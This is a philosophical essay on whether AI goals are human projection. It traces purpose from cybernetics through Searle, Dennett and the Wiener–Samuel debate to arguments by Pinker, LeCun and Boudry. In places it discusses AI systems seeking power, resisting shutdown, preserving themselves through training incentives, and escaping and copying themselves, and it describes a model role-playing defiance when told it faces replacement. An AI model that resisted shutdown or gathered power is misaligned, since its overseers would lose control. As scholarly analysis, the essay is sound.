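# The objection that AI goals are human projection, and the reply from real-world consequences

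## Purpose as a property of a system and as an observer's description

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) fear that advanced machines will seek power, while others doubt that a machine can seek anything. According to the projection objection, a machine's purposes exist only in an observer's description of it, so anyone who fears that it will want power has mistaken a way of describing the machine for a property of the machine. In the reply from consequences, defenders of the fear argue that a machine can gather resources or resist shutdown whether or not it has goals. The harm would come from what the machine does, so the fear can be reasonable even if the question about goals is unsettled.

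Both positions depend on the older question of what it takes for anything to have a purpose. The modern form of that question grew out of work on weapons in the 1940s.

### The homing torpedo

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would use tracking data to predict where an enemy plane would be by the time an anti-aircraft shell could reach it. The project failed, but *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. He and Bigelow developed this idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in a short philosophical paper. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) set out to classify the behaviour of any object, living or not, by its inputs and outputs, ignoring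 its internal structure.

In this classification, behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, which excludes the flight of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. Active behaviour that nobody interprets this way is random. Purposeful behaviour is divided further by whether signals from the goal correct it along the way. A frog's strike at a fly is too fast to correct, while a cat chasing a mouse corrects its course constantly and also predicts, running towards where the mouse is going to be.

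The correcting mechanism is negative feedback. The object's error, meaning its distance from the goal, controls what it does next, and the correction shrinks the error. When a ship turns, the signal reaching a homing torpedo comes from a new direction, and the torpedo's steering changes until it points at the ship again. A machine that corrects too strongly overshoots, receives an even stronger signal from the other side, and swings wider each time until it misses. Rosenblueth and his co-authors noticed that patients with disease of the cerebellum do much the same when they carry a glass of water to the mouth. They used the concept to form a hypothesis about the brain as well as to label behavior, tentatively suggesting that the cerebellum's main job is to control this kind of feedback.

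"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", but it does not treat all machines as purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to move without purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement does not tend towards any final condition. A gun can also be used for a purpose, but reaching a goal is not part of how it works, since a person can fire it at random.

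The definition and the examples locate purpose differently. "May be interpreted" makes purpose depend at least partly on the interpreter, and Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that the definition is vague. "Intrinsically" places the purpose in the torpedo. They are firmer about people, holding that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. The paper never really settles whether a machine's purposes belong to the machine or depend on the interpreter, and much of the later argument can be read as people adopting one of these views and ignoring the other.

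### Moving the purpose to the observer

Wiener used the name "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to *Second-order cybernetics* (Scott, 2021), the physicist Heinz von Foerster distinguished two orders of cybernetics in 1974. First-order cybernetics studies observed systems, while second-order cybernetics studies observing systems, including the people who do cybernetics.

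Von Foerster's later address *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* (1979) took as its motto a line from the Chilean neurophysiologist Humberto Maturana: "Anything said is said by an observer." He gave the example of a Mr X who calls a painting obscene, which tells us a lot about Mr X and very little about the painting. In discussing purpose, he followed the cybernetician Gordon Pask, who had distinguished an observer who stipulates the system's purpose from one who stipulates his own purpose. Von Foerster's interest in this distinction was largely moral. He argued that people who do not state their own purposes will find that somebody else has chosen for them, and will later plead that they were only obeying orders.

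The motto alone is a weak argument about machines. It also takes an observer to say that a torpedo weighs a ton, but nobody concludes that the weight belongs to the observer. The argument needs a reason to treat purpose differently from weight, and Maturana and Varela offer one in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*.

Maturana and Varela define a machine by the relations among its components, which they call its organisation. The organisation determines the conditions under which each state of the machine arises, and when those conditions occur, the state follows. Purpose plays no part in this process. An observer introduces it by putting the machine to some use, or viewing it in a wider setting, and connecting its inputs, its outputs and the setting. People describe machines this way because it is quick. Someone told that a device is for cutting grass can already work out much of the lawnmower's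 design. But any process that follows a predictable course can be described as having a purpose, so the fact that the description fits is not evidence that the process itself has one. Maturana and Varela apply this to organisms as well. They define a living thing as a system that continually produces its own components, as a cell does and a car does not, and conclude that living systems too are "purposeless".

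On this view, feedback doesn't make purpose a property of the torpedo. If a machine's output affects its input through the environment, the machine and its environment form one larger machine, so the torpedo, water and ship make up a single loop. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, side with Maturana on this point against the enactive view that organisms have purposes of their own. They compare such a loop to a drawn circle, which, unlike an arrow, doesn't point anywhere. An observer can pick out one part of the loop as the goal, but this is like choosing the standpoint that determines whether a moving object is approaching or moving away. They also give the example of a candle flame, which uses oxygen but not nitrogen to keep burning, though nobody supposes that it seeks oxygen.

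Villalobos and Ward are writing about organisms, and they allow that an organism might get its direction from something other than the loop. Describing the torpedo and ship as a circle seems to leave out an asymmetry. The torpedo compensates when the ship turns, but a ship whose crew has noticed nothing sails on regardless of what the torpedo does. A clock makes no such adjustment. Maturana and Varela could accept all this and treat it as a matter of organisation, without mentioning purpose. But torpedoes and clocks differ in this way however we describe them, and the difference is close to what the 1943 paper was meant to capture.

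### Three accounts of one thermostat

This dispute uses two terms from the philosopher John Searle. A feature is observer-independent if it exists regardless of what anyone thinks or says about it. *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* gives the mass and charge of an electron as examples. A feature is observer-relative if it exists only in relation to someone who describes, uses or interprets the thing, as when a stone from the beach is a paperweight because someone uses it as one.

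The word "relative" can mislead, though. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, points out that a chair is still a chair if nobody ever looks at it or sits on it, because somebody designed it as one. Similarly, whether a piece of paper is currency depends on what some authorised person once decided about such paper, and given that decision the question has an objective answer. So a feature can depend on people without depending on what anybody thinks about it now. This matters for machines because they nearly always have designers.

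In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools, and at 20 degrees it closes a contact that starts the heater. As the room warms, the strip bends back and the heater stops. Some of the thermostat's fame in philosophy comes from a story of Searle's, which Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints. Searle once asked John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy said it had three: that it's too hot in here, that it's too cold in here, and that it's just right.

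On the first account, held by Maturana and Varela, every purpose is relative to an observer. In the thermostat, the strip bends and the current flows, and "keeping the room at 20 degrees" is part of an observer's description of the strip, heater and room together. The purposes of the householder who set the dial, considered as a living system, are also part of an observer's description. This raises the worry of a regress. If the thermostat's purpose comes from an observer who uses it, and that observer's own purposes exist only in a further description, it is hard to see where the first purpose came from. Von Foerster saw that a theory of observers has to apply to the theorist, and thought that a mathematics of self-reference could deal with this circularity. It is doubtful that such a mathematics would answer the regress, since a consistent way of writing down self-reference doesn't obviously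 produce a purpose.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, stopped the regress at the brain. He took it as an empirical fact that intentionality, the property by which a mental state is about something, is a product of causal features of the brain in humans and animals. On this account, the householder's wish for a warm room is observer-independent. The thermostat has no such wish, and any purpose it has comes from the people who made it and use it. Searle also derives the meaning of words from the intrinsic intentionality of minds, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* explains.

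Searle (1990) remarks in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that we class things as thermostats by the physical effects they produce, so he does not think everything about a thermostat depends on an observer. We class things as computers by assigning 0s and 1s to their states. He argues that on the textbook definition the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it matches the program's structure. He grants that a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall, but he holds that somebody would still have to assign the 0s and 1s. He therefore considers a computer program further from physics than a thermostat. He later used the distinction between observer-relative and observer-independent features to argue against fears of superintelligent machines.

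The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks what ascribing a goal to a system is useful for. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes his intentional stance as a strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals, which for some systems is the most effective way to predict and explain what they do. Suppose someone puts a hot lamp next to the thermostat. "It wants 20 degrees and takes the room to be warmer than that" correctly predicts that the heater will stay off even though the room is cold. Predictions like this justify the ascription, but for a thermostat the justification is weak, since anyone who knows about the strip can predict the same thing without it.

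Maturana and Varela, Searle, and Dennett can all agree about how the strip, the contact and the heater work, but they disagree about the householder's purpose. For Maturana and Varela, it is as much a matter of description as the thermostat's. For Searle, she has it even if nobody ever describes her. Dennett applies the same test to her as to the thermostat, and she passes it far more impressively because there is so much more of her behaviour to predict. They also disagree about what could change their view of whether a machine has a purpose. For Maturana and Varela nothing could, since an organisation can't contain purpose. Searle would want to know whether the machine had causal powers like those of a brain, and no improvement in its behaviour would settle that for him. Dennett would look at the machine's behaviour, and would accept describing it as purposeful if people could predict it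 well only by treating it as pursuing something.

### Goals, power and dispositions

The remaining terms come up in arguments about AI and do not require a choice between these accounts.

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human-like properties, such as emotions and intentions, to things that are not human. Freire and colleagues cite an animation by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which triangles and circles move about a screen, and viewers report a scene of pursuit, fear and escape. The tendency is strong, and language strengthens it, because a sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" describes the program as a speaker. Freire and colleagues do not conclude that every psychological description of a machine is wrong, since an attribution that comes easily can still be correct.

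An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach something else. If a woman learns Italian only to read Dante, learning Italian is an instrumental goal, and reading Dante is her final goal or at least closer to one.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few instrumental goals serve very many final goals. For example, having more money and staying alive would help both someone who plans to open a bakery and someone who plans to sail round the world. For an AI, the usual candidates are resources, such as computing capacity, and continued operation. The thesis concerns what would be useful for reaching a goal, and leaves open whether a given machine has a goal and whether it would act on what is useful for reaching it.

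Power, in this debate, means control over resources and options that are useful for many different ends. Cash gives more power than a restaurant voucher of the same value, and an administrator's password to a company's network gives more power than permission to read one file. Under this definition, a system could in principle hold a lot of power without ambition, a wish to dominate, or any other human feeling about it.

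A system has a goal-directed disposition if it tends to reach the same outcome from varied starting points and despite obstacles. This tendency can be tested, and describing it doesn't require saying that the system wants the outcome. The thermostat has such a disposition to a limited degree. If the room starts at 12 degrees or at 17, or if someone opens a window for a while, the temperature returns to 20. But if someone unplugs the heater, the strip closes its contact to no effect, and the thermostat does nothing else about the cold. An observer chooses which outcome to test for, as Maturana and Varela would insist, but the system's behavior determines the result. The same test applies to an AI agent, which is an AI model that runs repeatedly with tools so that its outputs act on computers or on the world. One could give a coding agent several faulty programs, disable the tool it normally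 uses, and see whether it still produces working code.

Observing a disposition of this kind does not establish its cause. In language models, one possible cause is role-play, in which the model acts out a character suggested by its prompt and training text and has no stable aim of its own. A model that has just read that it is a ship's computer awaiting replacement may produce lines of defiance because ships' computers in fiction do. If so, the defiance should fade when the story changes, but a tester who varied only the obstacles would not discover this.

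## The argument that machines have no purposes of their own

In 1960 Wiener and Arthur Samuel of IBM argued in *Science* about whether a machine is safe because its purposes come from somebody else. Wiener warned that learning machines could escape their makers' control. His chief example was a checkers program Samuel had written, and Samuel replied that a machine has no will of its own. In 2014 Searle reached much the same conclusion for different reasons in a review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people.

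### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People took this to mean that they could always interfere with a machine. Wiener thought the checkers program already showed otherwise.

A simple game-playing program scores each legal move on factors such as pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces can move. Each factor has a fixed weight, and the program plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops playing from time to time and works out from its past games which weights would have corresponded best to winning. It then plays with the new weights, so a trick that used to beat it may fail. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs were clearly better at checkers than their programmers.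 The list of factors never changed, but the programmer had not chosen the new weights or the tactics that followed from them. Wiener said that the machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker.

A programmer who loses to his own checkers program can still turn the computer off, but Wiener argued that people may not understand what a machine is doing in time to stop it. He granted that they may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, though perhaps only long after it has finished its task. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. An off switch is similarly useless to an operator who doesn't know when to press it. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, unsaleable bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have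 stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from a war game might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points if the scoring rules don't match what the country wants. Wiener also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money after factory machinery kills his son.

The bottle factory does not need desires for any of this to happen. It makes bottles because its owner set it to make bottles, although his own aim was presumably to sell them. Wiener advised us to be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really desire. Elsewhere in the article he goes further, and writes of the "real tactical intentions" of a machine's operations. He also compares intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters, but the point about the factory does not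 depend on either passage.

Samuel's answer appeared in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Pessimists Archive). He made an exception for the occasional malfunction. He held that the intentions a machine seems to show are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). IBM experts also assured newspaper readers that electronic brains pose no threat, on a 1960 page that Freethink reproduces in *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*.

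Samuel concedes a lot with his phrase about subsidiary intentions. Suppose the programmer wants the program to win, and the learning procedure raises the weight on mobility. The program now gives up other advantages to keep its pieces mobile. The programmer never specified this preference and may not know about it, so it is odd to call it his intention. It fits Samuel's description of a subsidiary intention, and it is also close to an instrumental goal, because the program favours mobility only as far as it goes with winning. Mobility is also a small-scale form of power, since it keeps options open whatever the player tries next. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, gives a similar example from chess. A program that tunes its own parameters by playing against itself may come to put a high value on doubling its rooks on the c-file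 in certain positions, although no programmer told it to.

The checkers program still does not have an instrumental goal in the full sense. It never worked out that mobility helps it to win; the procedure found a correlation between mobility and won games and adjusted a number. Nor could it learn to favour a reliable electricity supply, because electricity was not on its list of factors. Samuel insisted that a machine cannot do a thing until somebody has instructed it how to proceed. That was a good reason not to worry about this program, but only because the program could do so little, regardless of where its purposes came from. Samuel's claim would also be true of a program with a wide range of actions and a general method for finding means to an end, yet that program could derive subsidiary intentions that would horrify its programmer.

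Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on a 1952 paper by Wiener, and Samuel (1981) used the occasion to describe Wiener's later worries as "an almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as "largely unjustified". In the 1952 paper, Wiener himself had located the danger in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" and denied that it lay in an independent will. Samuel thought this conclusion still held, even though computers had improved far beyond anything Wiener foresaw.

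Wiener may not have abandoned the conclusion by 1960, since a factory that buries its owner in bottles still embodies the owner's shortcomings. Both he and Samuel could trace the machine's purpose to a person. Samuel inferred that there was nothing to fear from the machine, and Wiener denied that this followed. Samuel cited the good that computers had done by 1981, but that is evidence about the computers of that period and does little to support his inference.

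Wiener returned to Samuel's program in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book on cybernetics and religion. There he says more cautiously that the computer learns "or at least appears to learn", and then defines learning without mentioning minds. A system that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones learns if it adjusts its method in a way that tends to improve its performance by some criterion, such as winning. Wiener then asks whether a creator can play a significant game against his own creature, as God does against the Devil in the Book of Job. The Devil seems to derive all his possibilities of action from God, yet God may lose if the contest is real. The book's opening comes closest to answering Samuel here, by suggesting that a maker can lose to his creature even if everything the creature can do comes from him.

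### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

Searle's review *What Your Computer Can't Know*, published in The New York Review of Books in October 2014, builds on his best-known thought experiment, the Chinese room. In it, a man who knows no Chinese follows a program for answering Chinese questions and passes for someone who understands the language. He has everything a computer running the program has, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, and later put this in terms of consciousness and intentionality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains.

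The review applies Searle's distinction between observer-relative and observer-independent features to arithmetic. When a person adds 2 and 2, her computation is observer-independent. The electrical changes in a pocket calculator are also observer-independent, but they amount to addition only relative to someone who can interpret them. New Savanna's blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes this passage at length. Searle makes the same argument about chess, saying that Garry Kasparov has to be conscious that his queen is under threat, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, was conscious of nothing and so did not literally play chess.

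He then turns to Bostrom's fear. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply to the review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, quotes his central claim that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He can easily imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight, but he finds it unrealistic that computers would set out to destroy us because of their own beliefs and desires, since he thinks they have none. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, the political theorist Peter Levine sympathetically restates the point, saying that a computer is no more likely to rise up against us than a table is, because neither of them wants anything.

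Searle anticipated the question of why appropriate behaviour isn't enough, and answered that for many purposes it is. If a computer can fly an aeroplane or win at chess, it doesn't matter whether it is conscious. But if the worry is about a "maliciously motivated superintelligence", he argued, the malice has to be real, and so the machine has to be conscious. His argument explains why malice requires consciousness, but not why a machine would need malice to destroy us. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made this objection in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), replying that the danger lies in what the machine does.

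### The argument step by step

Samuel and Searle reason differently, but a single outline covers both of them:

(1) A machine's purposes exist only in a description of it.

(2) A machine is dangerous in the feared way only if it really has the purpose of gaining power.

(3) So the danger is not real.

The outlined argument is valid only if a machine does not really have a purpose that exists only in a description of it. In that case, (1) implies that no machine really has the purpose of gaining power, and (2) then rules out the feared danger.

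Searle's work on social institutions makes the condition more problematic than it first appears. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), which New Savanna also quotes, he argues that money and governments exist only because people believe in them, yet there are objective facts about them. Wiener's factory owner is bankrupt only relative to human institutions, but the bankruptcy still harms him. Searle could answer that money has its effects through conscious people who act on their beliefs about it, whereas a machine does not move because somebody believes it has a purpose. That seems right, but then something other than the described purpose moves the machine, such as its circuits and program, and one would have to examine those to find out whether the machine is dangerous.

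The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. It does not cover people who use machines to kill, as Searle's robot example makes clear. It covers only machines for which (1) is true, and Searle did not think (1) was true of every machine anyone could build. He pointed out that an artificial heart really pumps blood, even without muscle tissue, while a computer model of a heart does not. Similarly, an artificial brain might be made of different materials from a real one and still be conscious, provided it duplicated the relevant causal powers. So (3) would hold only until someone built such a machine, and nobody knows when that would be.

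Several authors accept some version of (1), for different reasons. Maturana and Varela accept it because they think no system of any kind contains a purpose. This is the general version, and they did not use it to argue that AI is safe. Samuel thinks that a machine's apparent purposes belong to the programmer. Strictly speaking, this places them in the programmer's mind as well as in a description, but it still denies that the machine has them. Searle accepts (1) because he thinks the machine isn't conscious. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed alongside Bostrom's, accepts a claim much like (1) but still sees a problem. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that digital systems cannot think or know and are no cleverer than a toaster, but he worried about how much our surroundings were gradually enabling them to achieve.

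Many critics of the argument go after (2), as Hibbard did. But (1) has difficulties of its own, and they differ with the version.

### If no purpose is real, human purposes are not real either

If every purpose is observer-relative, a general plotting a coup has the purpose of gaining power only in somebody's description of him. Maturana and Varela count living things as machines, so (2) applies to him too and implies that he is not dangerous in the feared way, but he plainly is. Someone who holds the general version therefore has to say either that an observer-relative purpose is enough for danger, in which case a machine's purpose might be enough too, or that danger does not depend on purposes. Either answer removes the contrast between dangerous people and harmless machines.

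Samuel anticipated a related problem. He wrote that anyone who disagrees with him must believe either in magic or that "man's will is an illusion" and human actions are as mechanical as the machine's. He seems to have expected readers to reject both options. Maturana and Varela come close to accepting the second, and anyone who follows them no longer has Samuel's reason for fearing the general more than the computer.

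The best defence of the general version drops the contrast and uses the view to guard against bad inferences. Saying that a chess program "wants to win" predicts its moves well. A person who badly wanted to win might also bribe the referee, but the program's moves give no reason to expect that from it. When people use the word "wants", they bring in expectations formed from dealing with other people. Someone who remembers that the purpose belongs to the description will check each of these expectations against how the machine works. That is good advice and would dispel quite a few fears, but it can't dispel all of them in advance, because the check might show that some machine does act outside its game.

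A defender might also point out that people observe themselves, and so can stipulate their own purposes in von Foerster's sense. The general tells himself that he is going to take the capital and then acts on it, so his description of himself is part of what causes his action. Nothing like this happens in a torpedo. The difference is less clear for an AI agent that writes out a plan, which then becomes part of the input for its next step. To class the agent with the torpedo, the defender has to explain why the written plan doesn't count as a self-description. The obvious explanation is that the agent isn't conscious, but that replaces the general version of the argument with Searle's.

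A purpose may fall somewhere between being "in the machine" and being "in the description". In his letter, Floridi objects that Searle's division leaves out relational features. Whether something is food depends on the substance and the organism that eats it, not on anyone's opinion, and sand is never food. The usefulness of mobility to a checkers program seems similar, since it depends on the program and the rules of checkers, not on what a spectator thinks. In his published reply, Searle restates his division for the case of information but does not address the food example.

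### The programmer as the source

Samuel argues that machines, unlike people, have no purposes of their own because their purposes came from someone else. But many human purposes also came from someone else, and the origin of a purpose doesn't by itself determine what anyone will do. A boy whose family raises him to avenge a feud got his purpose from his relatives, and he is no less dangerous because of it. Critics of the fear of AI also point to natural selection as the source of human ambition, which is a separate argument about what kinds of purpose to expect.

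Samuel's position is more plausible as a claim about control. A programmer who dislikes a subsidiary intention can trace it to the rule that produced it and change the rule, which nobody can do with the boy. If programmers could always do this in time, the human origin of a machine's purposes would matter a great deal for its behaviour, because the machine would stay correctable. Wiener more or less granted that people could eventually trace the cause, but he doubted that they could do it before the damage was done. Samuel's principle about what comes out of a machine doesn't address that delay.

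The principle also becomes weaker as machines learn more. A programmer who writes a learning procedure has, in a sense, put in everything the procedure later produces. If that loose sense is enough, the principle can't be wrong, but it means only that the machine's behaviour has causes in its program and its experience. If the programmer must have specified each preference, the principle was already false of the checkers program.

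### Consciousness as the difference

Searle avoids Samuel's choice between magic and illusion because he holds that the brain is a mechanism that produces real desires. He thinks a machine could in principle do the same, but not merely by running a program. Levine supports him by noting that a mouse can feel fear and desire but his laptop can't. If desire came from processing power, we would expect the laptop to have more of it than the mouse. This is a decent argument against the film plot in which a computer keeps getting smarter until it becomes conscious and resents its owners. Levine concedes that he is no expert on the rival view that consciousness emerges from sufficiently complex processing, and asks only that its supporters argue for it.

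The claim that computation depends on an observer adds little to this argument. Searle argued in 1990 that people also assign computation to brains rather than discover it there. So the point about 0s and 1s doesn't separate brains from computers, and the argument has to rest entirely on consciousness. New Savanna similarly questions what the biochemistry of the brain has to do with the claim that machines compute only because we say so.

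Ned O'Gorman, a professor of communication, observed in The Hedgehog Review (2014) that an artificial heart duplicates only some of what a heart does. It pumps, but it may not skip a beat in terror. Pumping is enough for a patient who needs blood moved. Similarly, a machine may need only some of the brain's powers to be dangerous. If it needs only the power to select effective actions, the contrast between simulation and duplication gives little protection. Unlike a simulated heart, which moves no blood, a program connected to a stock exchange buys and sells real shares.

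As Häggström points out, Searle admitted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate the complete outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a duplicate of the plotting general would give the same orders as the general, even without consciousness. Searle therefore could not consistently reply that a machine needs consciousness to act effectively enough to threaten anyone. That reply would have made his version of (1) matter to behaviour, and people could have tested it by watching what machines can do.

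On the most defensible reading, Searle was classifying the harm. If an unconscious machine killed people, that would be an accident or somebody's crime, not an uprising. This distinction could matter for deciding whom to blame. Bostrom can accept all of this, since he says in a footnote quoted by MIRI that he makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality".

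## The claim that wanting power is a human trait read into machines

Searle denied that a computer can really want anything, but the psychological form of the projection objection does not depend on that claim. It allows that a machine might have goals in some sense, but holds that a craving for power belongs to creatures like us, and that people expect it of machines because they imagine machines as versions of themselves. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes this objection in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He describes motivation as "a kind of feedback and control", which is close to what Wiener and his co-authors said about the torpedo and leaves room for machines with goals. But he thinks stories of machine takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

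This form of the objection depends much more on facts. Its supporters have to show that people see motives where there are none, and that the fear of power-seeking machines comes from this habit rather than from an argument.

### How readily people see motives

The classic evidence is an animation of two triangles and a disc that viewers took for a scene of pursuit and escape. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, photographed cardboard shapes on a lit glass plate, moving them slightly between exposures. In the film, which lasts about two and a half minutes, the shapes move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel showed it twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women, 114 in all.

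They told the 34 people in the first group only to write down what happened. One woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. All the others described living things, usually people, but birds in two cases, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

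The 36 people in the second group were told to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of person the large triangle was. Of these, 35 used at least one word from a set that includes "aggressive", "bully", "dominating" and "power-loving". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question presupposed a person and because someone who wrote only "bad-tempered" also counts towards the 35.

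The stories also followed the film closely. Heider and Simmel thought that viewers found the large triangle strong mainly because it won the fight, and that they judged it the winner because it hit the small triangle more often and drove it back. When a third group of 44 watched the film in reverse, all but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. So viewers were responding to a real pattern in the movement. They went beyond the evidence when they explained that pattern with motives and feelings, though presumably none of them believed that the cardboard shapes really had any.

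Freire and colleagues describe one explanation of the habit, from the psychologist Justin Barrett. He thinks people detect agents too readily because mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator is far less harmful than missing a real one. This explanation is slightly awkward for critics of AI fears to use, since it implies that the false alarms were worth having. Whether they are worth having with AI depends on how likely the danger is and how burdensome the precautions would be, and we can't learn either from the psychology of detection.

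People ascribe mental states to chatbots too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Colombatto and Fleming in which a majority of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way these models are described to people affects such judgments. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how capable the models were of 40 things, such as having intentions or feeling tired, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). Those who saw the companion video gave an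 average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the others. The difference remained when the researchers excluded the capacities mentioned in the video, and it appeared again nine months later with 604 new participants.

So people's beliefs about a machine's mind can shift a little even when the machine hasn't changed, as the objection would predict. But the ratings themselves are a problem for the objection. The later survey used only ten capacities. Five of them (intentions, free will, thoughts, beliefs and self-awareness) averaged about 2.2 out of 7, while the other five, which included reasoning and knowing things, averaged 5.2. These participants thought that language models were fairly intelligent but had hardly any will of their own. If people naturally confused intelligence with ambition, the two averages would probably be closer. The participants were not people who write about AI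 risk, though, and those writers may think differently.

People can also miss goals that a machine does have. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants talked with Day, a chatbot whose designers had given it goals for the conversation. Some participants spoke of Day as having intentions, but one, after learning about the goals, reported having "had no clue" Day would have any.

### Survival in evolved and designed systems

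Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. A human despot's desire for power came from natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". He finds it telling that so few prophets of AI imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anybody.

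Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They argue that intelligence is an adaptation, like horns or sharp claws, and doesn't itself produce a drive to dominate. We tend to link the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for access to mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they "did not need to evolve a survival instinct".

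The elephants are decent evidence about dominance, but the fear about AI concerns control over resources. A female elephant with no interest in rank and no rivals would still need water and somewhere to graze.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who wrote *The Selfish Machine* with Simon Friederich, gives the evolutionary argument in more detail in an essay for Human Progress. He quotes Pinker's joke that women are an advanced intelligence without the instincts of a conquistador. In a footnote, Boudry adds that women too have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their aims, and he considers self-preservation the trait that needs explaining.

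Boudry argues that every goal of an evolved creature ultimately derives from getting its genes into the next generation, though no animal has to want this. Selection gave animals nearer goals, such as food, safety and sex, which tended to lead to offspring in the conditions where their ancestors lived. An animal must be alive to pursue nearly all of these, so staying alive underlies the rest. Boudry thinks selection also made people resist anyone who tries to override their goals. Until recently, evolved creatures were the only things we knew that pursued goals, so we imagine that an artificial agent's goals also rest on self-preservation. But a designer doesn't have to build it that way. A machine's goal can be confined to one task, like that of a chess engine, which doesn't resist being switched off even one move before mate.

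Boudry mentions two exceptions among animals, the honeybee that dies when it stings and the male mantis that the female eats after mating. They matter more than he suggests, because they show that survival is not the most basic thing even in evolved creatures. A worker bee defends a hive full of relatives, and the mantis has already mated, so neither death need mean many fewer descendants. Selection favours survival only where it helps reproduction, so survival is related to reproduction much as an instrumental goal is to a final one.

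Training a machine is also a kind of selection, since it keeps the changes that improve a score. If staying in operation improved the score, training might favour that too, even if nobody intended it. A chess engine can't learn this if nothing in its games involves the power supply, just as Samuel's checkers program could not learn to value electricity. A system trained on long tasks in a realistic computer environment might be different. The lack of natural selection doesn't settle the matter, because the answer also depends on what the training rewards.

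A machine might also try to preserve itself because it reasons that surviving would help it achieve its goals. Boudry recognises that Bostrom and others have this route in mind, and replies that it works only if the machine's goals persist and hold in every context, as a human's do. This reply is serious, but it depends on what kind of goals machines will have. Projection only explains why people might be wrong about those goals.

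Boudry accepts that his conclusion would change if people let AI systems compete through unsupervised variation and selection. The machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks the commercial race in AI already amounts to natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that it is more like domestication, since developers decide which systems get to "reproduce" and choose friendly and obedient ones. This is reassuring only to the extent that developers can tell which systems really are friendly and obedient. Boudry worries most about systems that escape and copy themselves, like domestic animals going feral, and thinks self-replicating AI should probably be banned.

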